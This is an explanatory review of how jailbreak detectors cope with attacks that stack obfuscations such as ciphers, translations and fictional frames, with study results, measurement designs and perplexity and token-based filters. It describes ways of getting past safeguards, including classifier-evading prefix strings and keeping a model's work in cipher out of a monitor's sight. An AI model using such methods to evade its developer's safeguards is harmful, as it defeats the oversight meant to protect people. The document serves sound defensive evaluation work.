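# How well jailbreak detectors withstand attacks that stack several obfuscation methods

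## Jailbreak detectors and stacked obfuscation

A jailbreak is one or more prompts written to get a language model to produce what its developer has restricted, such as working malware or instructions for a weapon. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) defines a jailbreak by the user's intent to get around restrictions on the model's output. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the nonprofit FAR.AI, counts only techniques that succeed in getting past a developer's safeguards. Researchers working on detection need NIST's definition, because a detector usually has to label an attempt before anyone knows whether it would have worked.

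A detector is any system that labels a prompt, or an exchange between a user and a model, as an attack or as harmless. It guards a language model, called the protected model, which developers also train to refuse harmful requests. To get past both the detector and this training, attackers often disguise a request by encoding it, translating it or putting it in a story. Each such change is a transformation, and a prompt that combines two or more is a stacked attack.

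Professional attackers commonly stack obfuscation methods. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, collected 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers (testers who attack a system to find its weaknesses). Nineteen used ciphers, and the collection ranged from single mechanisms to combinations of several. Beginners also stack methods. Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding the Guardrails*, had 48 master's students attack an Italian language model and labelled the 1,364 resulting conversations by technique. Most conversations had more than one label, although some of those techniques may have appeared in different turns rather than in one prompt. Even so, few studies test the same detector on single and stacked versions of the same request.

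### Where a detector sits

Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, surveyed published detectors, which they call guardrails, and sorted them by whether they act before the protected model runs, while it runs, or after it replies.

A detector placed in front of the model examines only the prompt. It can stop an attack before the model runs, but it must recognise the request in whatever form the attacker sends it. Four types of detector work mainly at this stage. Statistical filters flag text that differs from ordinary writing, such as strings to which a language model assigns a very low probability. Guard classifiers, such as Meta's Llama Guard, are trained specifically to label text as safe or unsafe. Decoding-based detectors try to restore the plain text, then pass the result to a classifier. General-purpose language models can also detect attacks when instructed to do so. Giarrusso and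 colleagues, for example, had GPT-5 judge whether a user was attempting a jailbreak.

Detectors inside the protected model use its hidden states (the vectors it computes between prompt and reply) or its gradients, which measure how much its output changes with small changes to its weights or input. JBShield compares hidden states and GradSafe compares gradients, while *TrajGuard* (2026) tracks the hidden states as the model writes its reply. These detectors generally need access to the model's internals, so most customers of a closed commercial model cannot use them.

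A detector can check the model's reply, either alone or together with the prompt, as an exchange classifier does. The reply may be plainly harmful even when obfuscation hid the harm in the prompt. Some attacks disguise the reply too, and the ciphers in Zhu and colleagues' collection scrambled outputs as well as inputs. Checking the reply also adds delay, since a complete check has to wait until the model has finished.

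### Three classes of transformation

Transformations differ in what they alter. Take a harmless question: "When does the library open on Saturday?"

| Class | What changes | The library question afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Characters or encoding | The symbols on the page | Jura qbrf gur yvoenel bcra ba Fngheqnl? |
| Language or wording | The words, with the meaning kept | Wann macht die Bibliothek am Samstag auf? |
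| Frame | The setting around the request | In a short story, a visitor asks a librarian when the library opens on Saturday. Write the librarian's answer. |

The first row uses ROT13, a toy cipher that moves every letter thirteen places along the alphabet. The second is a German translation.

Frames are the broadest class. *Compositional Jailbreaking* (Bugnot, Choi and colleagues, 2026) implements twelve common transformations. Two alter characters or encoding, two alter language or wording, and eight add a frame: a role, a story, a false claim of special privileges, or a set of made-up examples. The classes overlap. For example, NIST lists splitting a sensitive word into fragments as a change to words, but it could also be considered a change to characters.

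An encoding makes the request hard for a detector to read, while a frame usually leaves every word legible but makes the purpose hard to judge. For example, a novelist and an attacker can both ask for a scene set in a laboratory.

Adding a second layer by translating the library question into German and then applying ROT13 produces "Jnaa znpug qvr Ovoyvbgurx nz Fnzfgnt nhs?" A detector that handles German but not ROT13 cannot interpret this string. One that undoes ROT13 recovers a German sentence, which helps only if its classifier works in German.

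Bugnot and colleagues supply a notation for such stacks. Write $p^{(0)}$ for the original request and $M_i$ for the $i$-th transformation. Then

$$p^{(i)} = M_i\left(p^{(i-1)}\right), \qquad i = 1, \dots, k,$$

and $p^{(k)}$ is the prompt that the attacker sends. A single disguise has $k = 1$ and a stacked attack has $k \geq 2$. In the example, $p^{(0)}$ is the English question, $p^{(1)}$ the German one and $p^{(2)} = M_2(M_1(p^{(0)}))$ the scrambled German. Bugnot and colleagues studied two-layer stacks, and their twelve transformations give $12 \times 11 = 132$ ordered pairs. They had a language model carry out each transformation, so the same $M_i$ can return a different text on each run.

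The pairs are ordered because the same two transformations give the detector very different text depending on which comes first. If someone scrambles the library question and then places it in the story, the detector receives readable English with one unreadable line, whereas writing the story first and then scrambling everything produces a block of gibberish.

A later layer can also remove an earlier one. If a language model is asked to translate the ROT13 version into German, it may decode the text first and return plain German, which leaves only one disguise. Persistence means that a transformation is still present after later ones are applied. Any test of stacked attacks has to check for it, because an attack labeled as two layers may have only one.

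### Primitives and composites

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind FAR.AI's ranking of model safeguards, uses different terms for much the same thing. It calls each distinct jailbreak technique a primitive and a combination of two or more primitives a composite. The testers run and score variants, which are composites with every detail fixed, such as the file format or the wording of a persona.

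Their working set has 67 primitives in four roles. Twenty-three are core strategies, which carry the harmful request and can run as attacks on their own. A core strategy is typically a document or story with the request embedded in it. Twenty-one are augmentations, which support the attack without containing the request, such as by giving the model a persona. Seventeen are transformations in the narrow sense of text encodings, translations and conversions of text into another medium such as an image. The remaining six are follow-ups, which are fixed messages the attacker sends after the model's first reply.

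A fictional frame disguises a request, so it is a transformation in the general sense, but the Leaderboard uses the word more narrowly and classifies such frames as core strategies or augmentations. Timm and colleagues allow at most one narrow-sense transformation, such as an encoding, per variant, because chaining them tends to produce prompts that the model cannot parse. Their results therefore cover stacked frames and an encoding combined with frames, but not stacked encodings. Even under that limit, the primitives yield more than $10^8$ valid variants, far too many for a defender to collect and block one at a time.

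### Two proposed causes of failure

The usual explanation of why disguises work comes from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which proposed two causes. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and an attacker can write a prompt in which refusing would go against the first two. Role-play prompts do this, as do instructions about how the reply must begin or which words it may not contain.

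The second cause, mismatched generalization, arises because a model's general training covers far more kinds of text than its safety training. GPT-4 had learned to follow instructions in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. Wei and colleagues thought its safety training probably contained no such text, so the model could understand a request in Base64 without having learned to refuse it in that form.

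NIST adopted both causes in its taxonomy, and they correspond fairly well to the three classes. Encodings, rewordings and translations exploit mismatched generalization, and most frames exploit competing objectives. A stack that puts an encoded request inside a frame can exploit both at once.

Wei and colleagues tested such stacks on 32 harmful prompts. Their Base64 attack alone obtained an on-topic answer from GPT-4 for 34% of the prompts and from Claude v1.3 for 38%. Two instructions that steer the form of the reply did worse on their own, with 22% and 25% on GPT-4 and 0% and 16% on Claude v1.3. All three together reached 56% on GPT-4 and 66% on Claude v1.3, and a larger combination reached 94% and 81%. The smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo resisted the combinations because it could not interpret Base64, and a stack works only if the protected model can still interpret it.

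These figures come from stacked prompts, but they describe models from spring 2023 and are out of date. Results in mid-2026 vary much more between models. Timm and colleagues count a variant as a universal jailbreak when it succeeds on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one domain, such as chemistry or cyberattacks. Out of 1,000 randomly assembled variants, they found 63 universal jailbreaks against Grok 4.5, 18 against Gemini 3.1 Pro and none against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

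Neither study tested a detector on its own. Wei and colleagues examined the models' own refusals, and Timm and colleagues attacked complete commercial systems, in which refusal training and any filters act together. Wei and colleagues argued, but did not test, that a filter built on a weaker model than the one it protects will miss whatever only the stronger model can read. For example, a filter that cannot decode Base64 has no basis for flagging a request written in it.

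That argument applies mismatched generalization to the detector instead of the protected model, and results on single disguises give it some support. *TrajGuard* reports that Llama Guard 3 did badly on prompts in cipher. Competing objectives should apply less well to detectors. A classifier whose only task is to output "safe" or "unsafe" is not meant to follow the user's instructions, so a frame has to make it misclassify the content. A general-purpose model used as a detector is still trained to follow instructions, and could be open to both problems.

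### What the rates measure

Three rates recur in this literature. The detection rate is the share of attack prompts that the detector flags. Wang and colleagues report the share that gets through, which they call the "pass guardrail rate". The false alarm rate is the share of harmless prompts that the detector flags. Detection and false alarm rates mean little without each other, since a detector that flagged every prompt would have a perfect detection rate.

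Small differences in false alarm rates add up when a detector screens many prompts. On one set of harmless prompts, *GuardrailAgent* (2026) measured false alarm rates of 0.1% and 0.6% for the guard classifiers Llama Guard 4 and PromptGuard, and 2.2% for OpenAI's moderation service. Over a million harmless prompts, those rates would mean 1,000, 6,000 and 22,000 false alarms.

The attack success rate is the share of attack prompts that obtain a harmful answer serving the original request. Checking that the answer serves the request is especially important for stacked attacks, because each added layer makes the model more likely to misread the request. Wei and colleagues give the example of a model that explains how to make a bath bomb when the user asked about a bomb. Bugnot and colleagues therefore count a success only when one classifier labels the answer unsafe and a second confirms that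 it satisfies the original intent.

A prompt that slips past the detector is thus not yet a successful attack, since the protected model may still refuse or misunderstand. For a detector that blocks whatever it flags before the model runs,

$$\text{attack success rate} = (1 - \text{detection rate}) \times h,$$

where $h$ is the share of missed attacks that obtain a harmful answer.

A detector can miss almost every attack even when most of those attacks fail against the protected model. *HE-Guardrail* (2026), a study of detectors that run on encrypted prompts, tested Llama Guard, JBShield and GradSafe against six families of attack, including ActorAttack, which spreads a request over a conversation. All three detectors let through between 98.5% and 99.8% of the ActorAttack sessions. With Llama Guard in place, only 16.2% of the sessions succeeded, because the protected model withstood most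 of the rest by itself. Llama Guard made almost no difference, since 16.3% succeeded without any detector.

JBShield, by contrast, flagged 23% of the attacks on average across the six families, but the attack success rate stayed at 11.0%, the same as with no detector. The attacks it caught would apparently have failed anyway. A detection rate can therefore rise without improving safety if the detector catches only prompts that the protected model already stops.

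*GuardrailAgent* deals with this by testing only on prompts that drew a harmful answer from the protected model, an open model called ChatGLM3-6B. It measures what share of these prompts the detector misses at the input, and what share of the missed ones a second check catches in the reply. The same precaution suits stacked attacks, because extra layers can make a prompt unreadable to both the detector and the protected model, and missing such a prompt does no harm.

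## How transformations interact, and how to measure the effect on detection

Adding a second transformation to a jailbreak usually does not make it more effective. The most systematic evidence comes from Bugnot and colleagues, who applied their 132 ordered pairs of transformations to 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public benchmark. They sent the resulting prompts to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and DeepSeek's chat model. They chose these older models because the stronger safeguards of newer systems might have blocked all the weaker transformations and hidden the differences between pairs.

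A pair had to pass two tests. Both transformations had to persist in the final prompt, and the pair had to have a higher attack success rate (ASR) than either transformation had alone:

$$\text{ASR}(A \text{ then } B) > \max\big(\text{ASR}(A),\ \text{ASR}(B)\big).$$

Between 5% and 14% of the 132 pairs (roughly 7 to 18) passed both tests, depending on the model. Bugnot and colleagues report that no pair consistently raised the success rate on all three models.

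Bugnot and colleagues measured whether models complied and tested no detectors. They also combined at most two layers, and attackers can use more. A pair of transformations that doesn't increase compliance could still cause a detector to miss more attacks. In *The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026), for instance, a small guard classifier tended to label combined prompts as benign, although it still flagged most of those about malware and data theft.

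### Why most pairs fail

When two transformations are stacked, one often disappears. In the median pair on DeepSeek's model, both persisted in only 134 of the 520 prompts. Order made a large difference. When the first step corrupted characters, most pairs produced no prompts in which both persisted, apparently because the garbled text disrupted the next step. Frames survived much better. False claims, for example, persisted alongside the other transformation in about 420 prompts on average.

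The low persistence rates are partly an artefact, because Bugnot and colleagues had a language model perform every step. A short program can encode a question and paste the result into a fixed story, and both layers will be there every time. The 28 jailbreaks in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* all use templates and fixed encodings in this way. The low rates therefore describe one careless way of stacking, which a competent attacker can avoid.

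Even when both layers persisted, a weak one could make a strong one less effective. A fictional setting was the most effective single transformation, with success rates of 47% to 70% on the three models, while the other eleven averaged between 3% and 10%. Adding fiction to a weak disguise often raised that disguise's success rate, but the combination generally did worse than fiction alone. However, one of the paper's tables marks a pair that includes fiction as a gain on all three models, which contradicts the paper's statement that no pair achieved this.

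The 5% to 14% figure also depends on how the researchers did the analysis. Before testing for gain, they set aside the half of the pairs with the lowest persistence but kept them in the denominator. About 10% to 28% of the remaining pairs passed. A pair's success rate also covers only the prompts in which both layers persisted, while the rates for single transformations cover all 520 prompts. The prompts in which both layers persisted may be easier or harder than the rest.

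A combination counted as a gain if its success rate exceeded that of the better single transformation by any amount. With 134 prompts and a success rate near 10%, the standard error is about 2.6 percentage points, so chance alone could have produced some of the gains and hidden others.

### The attacker's trade-off

An obfuscated request must evade the detector and remain readable to the protected model, but the same obfuscation can hide it from both. The attack success rate is the share of attacks the detector misses times $h$, the share of missed attacks that obtain a harmful answer. Adding a second layer of obfuscation can raise one of these shares while lowering the other.

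Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector catches 80% of attacks with one layer and that the model gives a harmful answer to half of those it misses. The attack success rate is $0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.10$. Adding a second layer cuts the detection rate to 40%, but the model now gives a harmful answer to only 10% of missed attacks, so the success rate falls to $0.6 \times 0.1 = 0.06$. The detector misses three times as many attacks, but fewer attacks succeed overall. The second layer would have helped the attacker only if the model had answered more than $0.10 / 0.6$, or about 17%, of missed attacks harmfully.

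Researchers have to measure $h$ on the missed prompts. Suppose the model would answer 20% of two-layer prompts without a detector. Multiplying by the detector's miss rate gives $0.6 \times 0.2 = 12\%$, but this assumes that the detector and the model fail independently. If the detector misses only prompts that the model cannot read either, the true rate is zero. If it misses every prompt that the model would answer, the rate is 20%.

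The value of $h$ also depends on what counts as a harmful answer. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) tested seven small open models on several obfuscation methods, each used separately. The models gave harmful or partly harmful answers to 62.3% of the obfuscated prompts, but fully harmful answers to 7.1%. Counting only fully harmful answers would therefore lower the measured attack success rate by a factor of almost nine.

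### How much ability models keep under a jailbreak

In the invented example, the second layer cut $h$ from 50% to 10%. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* provides evidence on whether real disguises lower $h$ that much. Anthropic researchers applied their 28 jailbreaks to harmless biology and science questions as a stand-in for harmful ones, assuming that a disguise that confuses a model about one kind will also confuse it about the other.

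They ran each question through one of ten prompting strategies, such as telling the model to decode the text before reasoning about it. They then applied the jailbreak and graded the model's answer. For every jailbreak they kept the score of the best strategy, since a determined attacker would look for it. The loss is the share of normal accuracy that the model gives up:

$$\text{loss} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy with the jailbreak}}{\text{accuracy without it}}.$$

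Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model tested, lost 33.1% on average across five benchmarks, while Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting lost 7.7%. Much of the difference came from how well the models could decode the text. Decoding success correlated with accuracy (0.79) in a check of transcripts from three models, and Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not.

These figures suggest that the invented example is optimistic for the defender. If the second layer reduced $h$ only by Opus 4.6's average loss, $h$ would fall from 50% to about 46%, and the attack success rate would be $0.6 \times 0.46 \approx 0.28$, nearly three times the rate with one layer. Even with Haiku 4.5's larger loss, the attack success rate would be about 0.20. This is only an illustration, because the losses are averages over very different jailbreaks and compare each one with no jailbreak.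 They also measure only how well a model answers, not whether it would refuse.

The study may overstate how much capability models keep under jailbreaks, because all its questions were multiple-choice. In two-turn strategies, the model received the answer options in plain text after its first reply, so it could sometimes pick the right one without understanding the question. But guessing cannot explain the strongest model's results. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, Opus 4.6 averaged 87.3% under the jailbreaks and 92.4% without them.

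Extra complexity still leads to losses, which rose with the number of tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes) that a jailbreak added, with a rank correlation of 0.69. The pattern held separately for ciphers and for other jailbreaks. Unusual text did not predict losses once the researchers accounted for length. Because layering lengthens prompts, a stack should generally cause larger losses than its separate layers. This is an inference, because Zhu and colleagues did not compare their stacked jailbreaks with the separate layers.

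Jailbreaks reduced accuracy more on reasoning than on recall. The models lost an average of 21.8% of their accuracy on GPQA Diamond and 12.0% on a biology benchmark that mostly tests knowledge. In a preliminary test on longer research tasks, where Opus 4.6 searched the web and delegated work to copies of itself, it lost an average of 40% of its normal score across nine jailbreaks.

That test also showed that it can be hard for attackers to keep a model working in cipher. By default, the model decoded the instructions once and then worked in plain text, which a monitor could have read. The researchers had to coax it to continue in cipher, and it did so in only 27.5% to 76.5% of its turns, depending on the cipher.

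Zhu and colleagues applied each jailbreak to 25 harmful biology prompts and scored the resulting exchanges with Anthropic's exchange classifier. Most jailbreaks almost never got past it, regardless of how much they reduced the model's performance. Some elaborate ciphers got past it 52% to 92% of the time but reduced the model's performance by about a third, consistent with the trade-off between evasion and performance.

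The exception was Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated search for a string to put in front of the question. It evaded the classifier 92% to 100% of the time and reduced the model's performance by less than 5%. Strings that were better at fooling the classifier did not reduce performance more. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the string influences the classifier but leaves the question unchanged, so the model can ignore the string and answer. The trade-off therefore constrains disguises that hide the request from both the detector and the model, but it gives much less protection against an adaptive attacker who can target the detector alone.

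### A four-cell test for detectors

To measure how stacking transformations A and B affects a detector, researchers need four versions of the same harmful requests: plain, with A only, with B only, and with both. Without the single-transformation versions, a drop in detection between the plain and stacked prompts could be due entirely to A. The requests need to be the same in every version because a difference in topic could otherwise be mistaken for an effect of the transformations.

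The detector's threshold, the score above which it flags a prompt, has to stay the same throughout, because lowering it would raise both detection and false alarms. Researchers can set it once, for example where the detector flags 1% of ordinary harmless prompts. Using the same false alarm rate for every detector also makes their results comparable.

If a layer has vanished from some of the stacked prompts, researchers should drop the corresponding requests from all four versions so that every rate covers the same requests. If the transformations can be applied in either order, each order needs its own stacked version, because order can affect which layers persist.

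Consider an invented result:

| Version of the requests | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Plain | 95% |
| A only | 70% |
| B only | 60% |
| A and B | 15% |

The stack is clearly much harder to detect than either disguise alone. It is less clear whether the two layers together reduce detection by more than their separate effects would predict.

A alone lowers the detection rate by 25 percentage points, and B alone lowers it by 35. If these losses added up, the detector would still catch $95 - 25 - 35 = 35\%$ of the stacked prompts. It catches only 15%, so the layers reinforce each other strongly when the effect is measured in percentage points.

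The alternative is to add the losses in log-odds. The odds of detection are the share caught divided by the share missed, which gives 19 for the plain prompts, 2.33 for A and 1.5 for B. Adding changes in the logarithm of the odds is the same as multiplying changes in the odds, so the prediction for the stack is

$$\text{odds}_{AB} = \frac{\text{odds}_A \times \text{odds}_B}{\text{odds}_{\text{plain}}} = \frac{2.33 \times 1.5}{19} \approx 0.184.$$

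Odds of 0.184 correspond to a detection rate of $0.184 / 1.184$, or about 16%. The measured rate of 15% is almost exactly what two separate effects would produce, so there is no sign that the transformations reinforce each other.

A third method multiplies the original detection rate by the fraction that remains after each transformation. A leaves $70/95$ and B leaves $60/95$, so the predicted detection rate for the stack is 44%. This makes the reinforcement look even stronger than it does in percentage points.

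Log-odds work better than percentage points near 0% and 100%, because adding percentage-point drops can give an impossible result. For example, if a detector catches 95% of undisguised attacks and two disguises each lower that rate by 60 points, the predicted rate for both together is minus 25%. Adding changes in log-odds always gives a rate between 0% and 100%. Log-odds also suit a simple model in which each disguise lowers every prompt's score by a fixed amount. If the attack prompts' scores follow a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve close to the normal one, each layer then lowers the log-odds of detection by a fixed amount. Real detectors need not behave this way, so a claim that layers reinforce each other should state which scale it uses.

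The stack's detection rate of 15% is lower than the 60% for B, the more damaging single disguise, regardless of the scale used to combine the losses. This comparison is the detector's counterpart to the gain test that Bugnot and colleagues used. For someone running the detector, the measured 15% also matters more than whether the layers interacted.

Small samples make interactions especially hard to establish. With 100 requests in each version, a measured rate of 15% has a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 23%. If the four samples were independent, the log-odds prediction would have an even wider interval, about 6% to 35%, mainly because the plain rate of 95% is based on only five missed prompts. Using the same requests in every version can reduce this uncertainty if the researchers keep the verdict on each prompt as well as the totals.

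### When a model fails to understand

A study close to the four-cell design exists for models' replies, but not for detectors. Maddula (2026), in *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs*, wrote each of 300 harmful requests in seven forms and collected 10,500 replies from five small open models. An automated judge sorted most of the replies into four outcomes: harmful, safe, failure to understand, and unclear.

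One of the seven forms is a stack. It combines a question frame containing emojis with a spelling that replaces letters with numbers, and it also swaps some letters for lookalikes from another alphabet. Because the frame and the number spelling each appear in a form of their own, their results can stand beside those of the stack:

| Form of the request | Harmful replies | Safe replies | Failures to understand |
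|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 22.9% | 76.9% | 0.3% |
| Question frame with emojis | 20.3% | 79.6% | 0.1% |
| Number spelling with emojis | 2.4% | 60.4% | 36.5% |
| Stack of frame, number spelling and lookalikes | 2.4% | 62.4% | 34.5% |
| Base64 with an instruction to decode | 0.1% | 32.9% | 65.6% |

Adding the other layers to number spelling made little difference to the overall results. The low rate of harmful replies came mainly from failures to understand the requests, rather than from better judgement. Of the 343 requests that had drawn a harmful reply in plain form, 235 were misunderstood when stacked, and only 65 drew a safe reply. In one case, Mistral 7B said it had decoded a Base64 request for help with a database attack, then gave a recipe for tomato sauce. An evaluation that recorded only whether replies were harmful would have counted both misunderstandings and safe replies as successes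 for safety.

These were small models, running in a compressed form that may have made them worse at reading disguised text. A detector test that uses such a model to estimate $h$ could make a stacked attack look harmless when a stronger model would understand it. The totals also depend heavily on Mistral 7B, which produced 85% of the harmful replies.

It was hard to tell safe replies from confused ones. For the forms that used number spelling or encoding, Maddula had 29 replies labelled as failures to understand checked, and a human annotator agreed with only 19 of those labels. The evaluation also included no harmless requests in the same forms, so it cannot show whether the models handled disguised text poorly in general or reacted differently because the requests were harmful.

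### Why harmless prompts need the same disguises

A system can refuse every disguised attack by refusing all disguised text, including harmless requests. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, tested for this with 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching themes. They gave four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters the plain and encoded versions of these requests. To encode a request, they replaced Latin letters with Cyrillic lookalikes and added a sentence saying that the text was encoded.

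| Model | Plain requests refused (harmful / harmless) | Encoded requests refused (harmful / harmless) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% / 10% | 99% / 99% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92% / 11% | 91% / 30% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 95% / 16% | 93% / 48% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% / 1% | 91% / 63% |

All four models look safe and nearly identical when tested only on encoded harmful requests, but they differ on harmless ones. Llama refused 99% of the harmless requests too, so its refusals no longer depended on what the user was asking. Qwen still distinguished the two kinds of request fairly well.

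Zhang and colleagues call the difference between the two refusal rates the harm gap. Llama's fell from 82 percentage points to zero, and Qwen's from 81 to 61. Each model could decode harmful and harmless requests about equally well, so confusion does not explain the change. The result depends on the encoding, as Llama kept a gap of 18 points with one that used mathematical bold letters.

The experiment also paired the sentence announcing an encoding with harmless requests in plain text. Llama refused 83% of these requests, while Qwen refused 12%. The announcement therefore caused most of Llama's loss, and the altered letters caused Qwen's. The experiment tested plain text, the announcement alone, and the announcement with the encoding, but not the encoding alone, so it cannot show how the announcement and the encoding interact.

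The same reasoning applies to detectors, which flag prompts rather than refuse them. Their equivalent of the harm gap is the detection rate minus the false alarm rate, both measured on prompts in the same disguise. Measuring false alarms only on plain text would not reveal whether a detector flags everything unusual. Such controls are rare. Only one of eleven papers on disguised attacks that Zhang and colleagues examined reported how often a system wrongly flagged or refused harmless prompts in the same disguises.

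Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026), in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, provide this comparison for an actual detector, a guard classifier with 0.6 billion parameters. They applied eight single disguises to the same Russian requests, about 345 harmful and 450 harmless. Four of the eight appear here beside the plain versions:

| Version | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Difference (percentage points) |
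|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 95.9% | 5.3% | 90.6 |
| All lower case | 95.4% | 3.3% | 92.1 |
| All capitals | 93.0% | 17.3% | 75.7 |
| Typed with the wrong keyboard layout | 87.5% | 26.2% | 61.3 |
| Informal rewording | 69.3% | 10.7% | 58.6 |

Using the wrong keyboard layout reduces detection much less than informal rewording does, but the two damage the detector almost equally once false alarms are counted. Typing in capitals barely affects detection but more than triples false alarms, and many harmless users type in capitals.

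A detection rate measured at a fixed threshold can also hide a rise in false alarms on disguised harmless prompts. To bring false alarms on the wrong keyboard layout back down to 5.3%, an operator would have to raise the threshold, and detection would then fall below 87.5%, though Oblakov and colleagues do not report how far. A complete test therefore has eight cells, covering four versions of the harmful requests and the same four versions of harmless ones. It reports results first at the fixed threshold, then with the threshold reset to give the same false alarm rate in each version.

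In the invented example, the detector caught 15% of the stacked attacks. If it also flags 15% of harmless prompts with the same transformations, a flag gives no information about harm, and moving the threshold is unlikely to help much. If it flags only 0.1% of them, its scores still partly separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. A lower threshold for text disguised this way might then catch more of the attacks, if the operator can recognise the disguise.

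Training on disguised examples does not easily solve the problem. Oblakov and colleagues trained their classifier on both harmful and harmless prompts in disguise, including text typed in the wrong keyboard layout. Over six rounds of added data and one change of training objective, catching more disguised attacks repeatedly meant more false alarms on disguised harmless prompts, and reducing those false alarms meant missing more attacks. Every version was the same size, so the experiments do not test whether a larger model would avoid this tradeoff.

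## Filters based on text statistics

The simplest detectors measure how unusual a prompt's text is without interpreting the request. They need little compute, and most encodings make text look very unusual. Stacking obfuscation methods can strengthen that signal or hide it, depending on the order of the layers and how much ordinary prose surrounds the encoded part.

### Perplexity

A language model processes text one token at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicted the tokens that actually came next. For a prompt $x$ of $t$ tokens,

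$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right),$$

where $p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ is the probability that the model gave to token $i$ after reading the tokens before it. The negative logarithm gives each token a score, which is higher for less likely tokens. The formula averages these scores and then takes the exponential, which undoes the logarithm. If the model gave every token a probability of 1/20, each score would be about 3 and the perplexity would be 20, as if the model had been choosing among 20 equally likely tokens each time.

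A perplexity filter flags any prompt whose perplexity exceeds a threshold. In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) used GPT-2, a small language model, to score about 1,400 attacks in which a search algorithm had added a string of odd tokens to a harmful request. Nearly 90% of the attacks scored above 1,000, and the best single threshold was 997. But some harmless prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks. These were typically single words or short phrases that contained code, mathematics, misspellings or a language other than English.

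Perplexity filters are less reliable on short texts because one odd token can dominate the average. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports a GPT-2 perplexity of 137 for "This film is good". Misspelling the last word as "goodd" raises it to 1,045, which exceeds Alon and Kamfonas's threshold. Replacing "good" with "bad" reverses the meaning but raises the perplexity only to 237.

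Researchers set the perplexity threshold in different ways. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, used the highest perplexity of any undisguised harmful request in AdvBench, so their filter let all of those requests through by design. Mura, Piras and colleagues (2025), in *LatentBreak*, chose the value that only three of 600 harmless prompts (0.5%) exceeded. Because so few prompts determine that threshold, a different harmless sample could move it considerably.

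A threshold also works only for the model that computed the scores, because perplexities from different models are not comparable (*An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, 2024). It may not suit a new set of harmless prompts either. The baseline perplexity filter in *DecipherGuard* (2025) had a threshold meant to keep false alarms within 1%, but it flagged 26.75% of harmless prompts and 28.67% of the disguised attacks.

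### Characters per token

*Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) proposed a filter that takes less compute because it needs no language model, only the tokenizer that splits text into tokens. Most tokenizers build their vocabulary by repeatedly merging the pairs of symbols that occur together most often in a large body of text. Common words end up as single tokens. Enciphered words are rare in that text, so the tokenizer splits them into short fragments.

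The filter flags a prompt when its average number of characters per token falls below a threshold. In one example, GPT-4o's tokenizer split a 613-character English passage into 128 tokens, or 4.8 characters per token. After a Caesar cipher shifted each letter three places, the same passage took 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token.

To set the threshold, Zychlinski and Kainan collected about 20,000 English prompts from seven public datasets and encoded each one in five ways: reversed text, Base64, a Caesar cipher, binary code and leetspeak, which replaces letters with similar-looking numbers. With the originals, this made about 120,000 prompts. For each of four tokenizers, they chose the threshold that best separated the plain prompts from all the encoded ones.

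| Tokenizer | Threshold (characters per token) | Accuracy on reversed text | Accuracy on each of the other four encodings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 2.69 | 99.4% | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o | 2.92 | 99.4% | 99.6% |
| Llama 3.2 | 2.71 | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| Gemma 3 | 2.81 | 99.1% | 99.4% |

With any given tokenizer, the filter has the same accuracy on four very different encodings. This is probably because it caught practically all of these encoded prompts and its errors were false alarms on the same few plain prompts each time. Half the prompts in each comparison were plain, so an accuracy of 99.6% would mean a false alarm rate of about 0.8%. By the same reasoning, the rate would be about 0.4% with Llama's tokenizer and 1.2% with Gemma's.

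Those rates apply to English. Chinese and Arabic text also has few characters per token, so the filter cannot reliably distinguish it from encoded text. Zychlinski and Kainan address this by also running the older GPT-2 tokenizer, which usually produces more than one token for each Chinese or Arabic character. That pattern identifies the script, so the filter can treat such prompts separately. They did not test encoded text in those scripts.

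Perplexity separated the plain and encoded prompts less clearly than characters per token did. One reason may be that strange text can still be predictable. Alon and Kamfonas found that prompts ending in twenty exclamation marks had a perplexity below 18, because after the first few marks the next one is easy to predict. Binary code repeats two digits, so it could also be easy to predict.

None of these accuracy figures comes from stacked attacks, because every encoded prompt in the dataset has exactly one encoding, applied to the whole text. Zychlinski and Kainan considered encoded text inside ordinary prose, but illustrated it with a single example and reported no detection or false alarm rate.

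### How a second layer changes the score

If an attacker writes a story around a request and then encodes everything, the whole prompt is unusual, and its extra length makes the average more reliable. Both filters should detect this at least as easily as the encoded request alone. Encoding the text a second time should make little difference, because the encoded text already looks nothing like ordinary writing. These predictions are inferred from attacks that use a single disguise.

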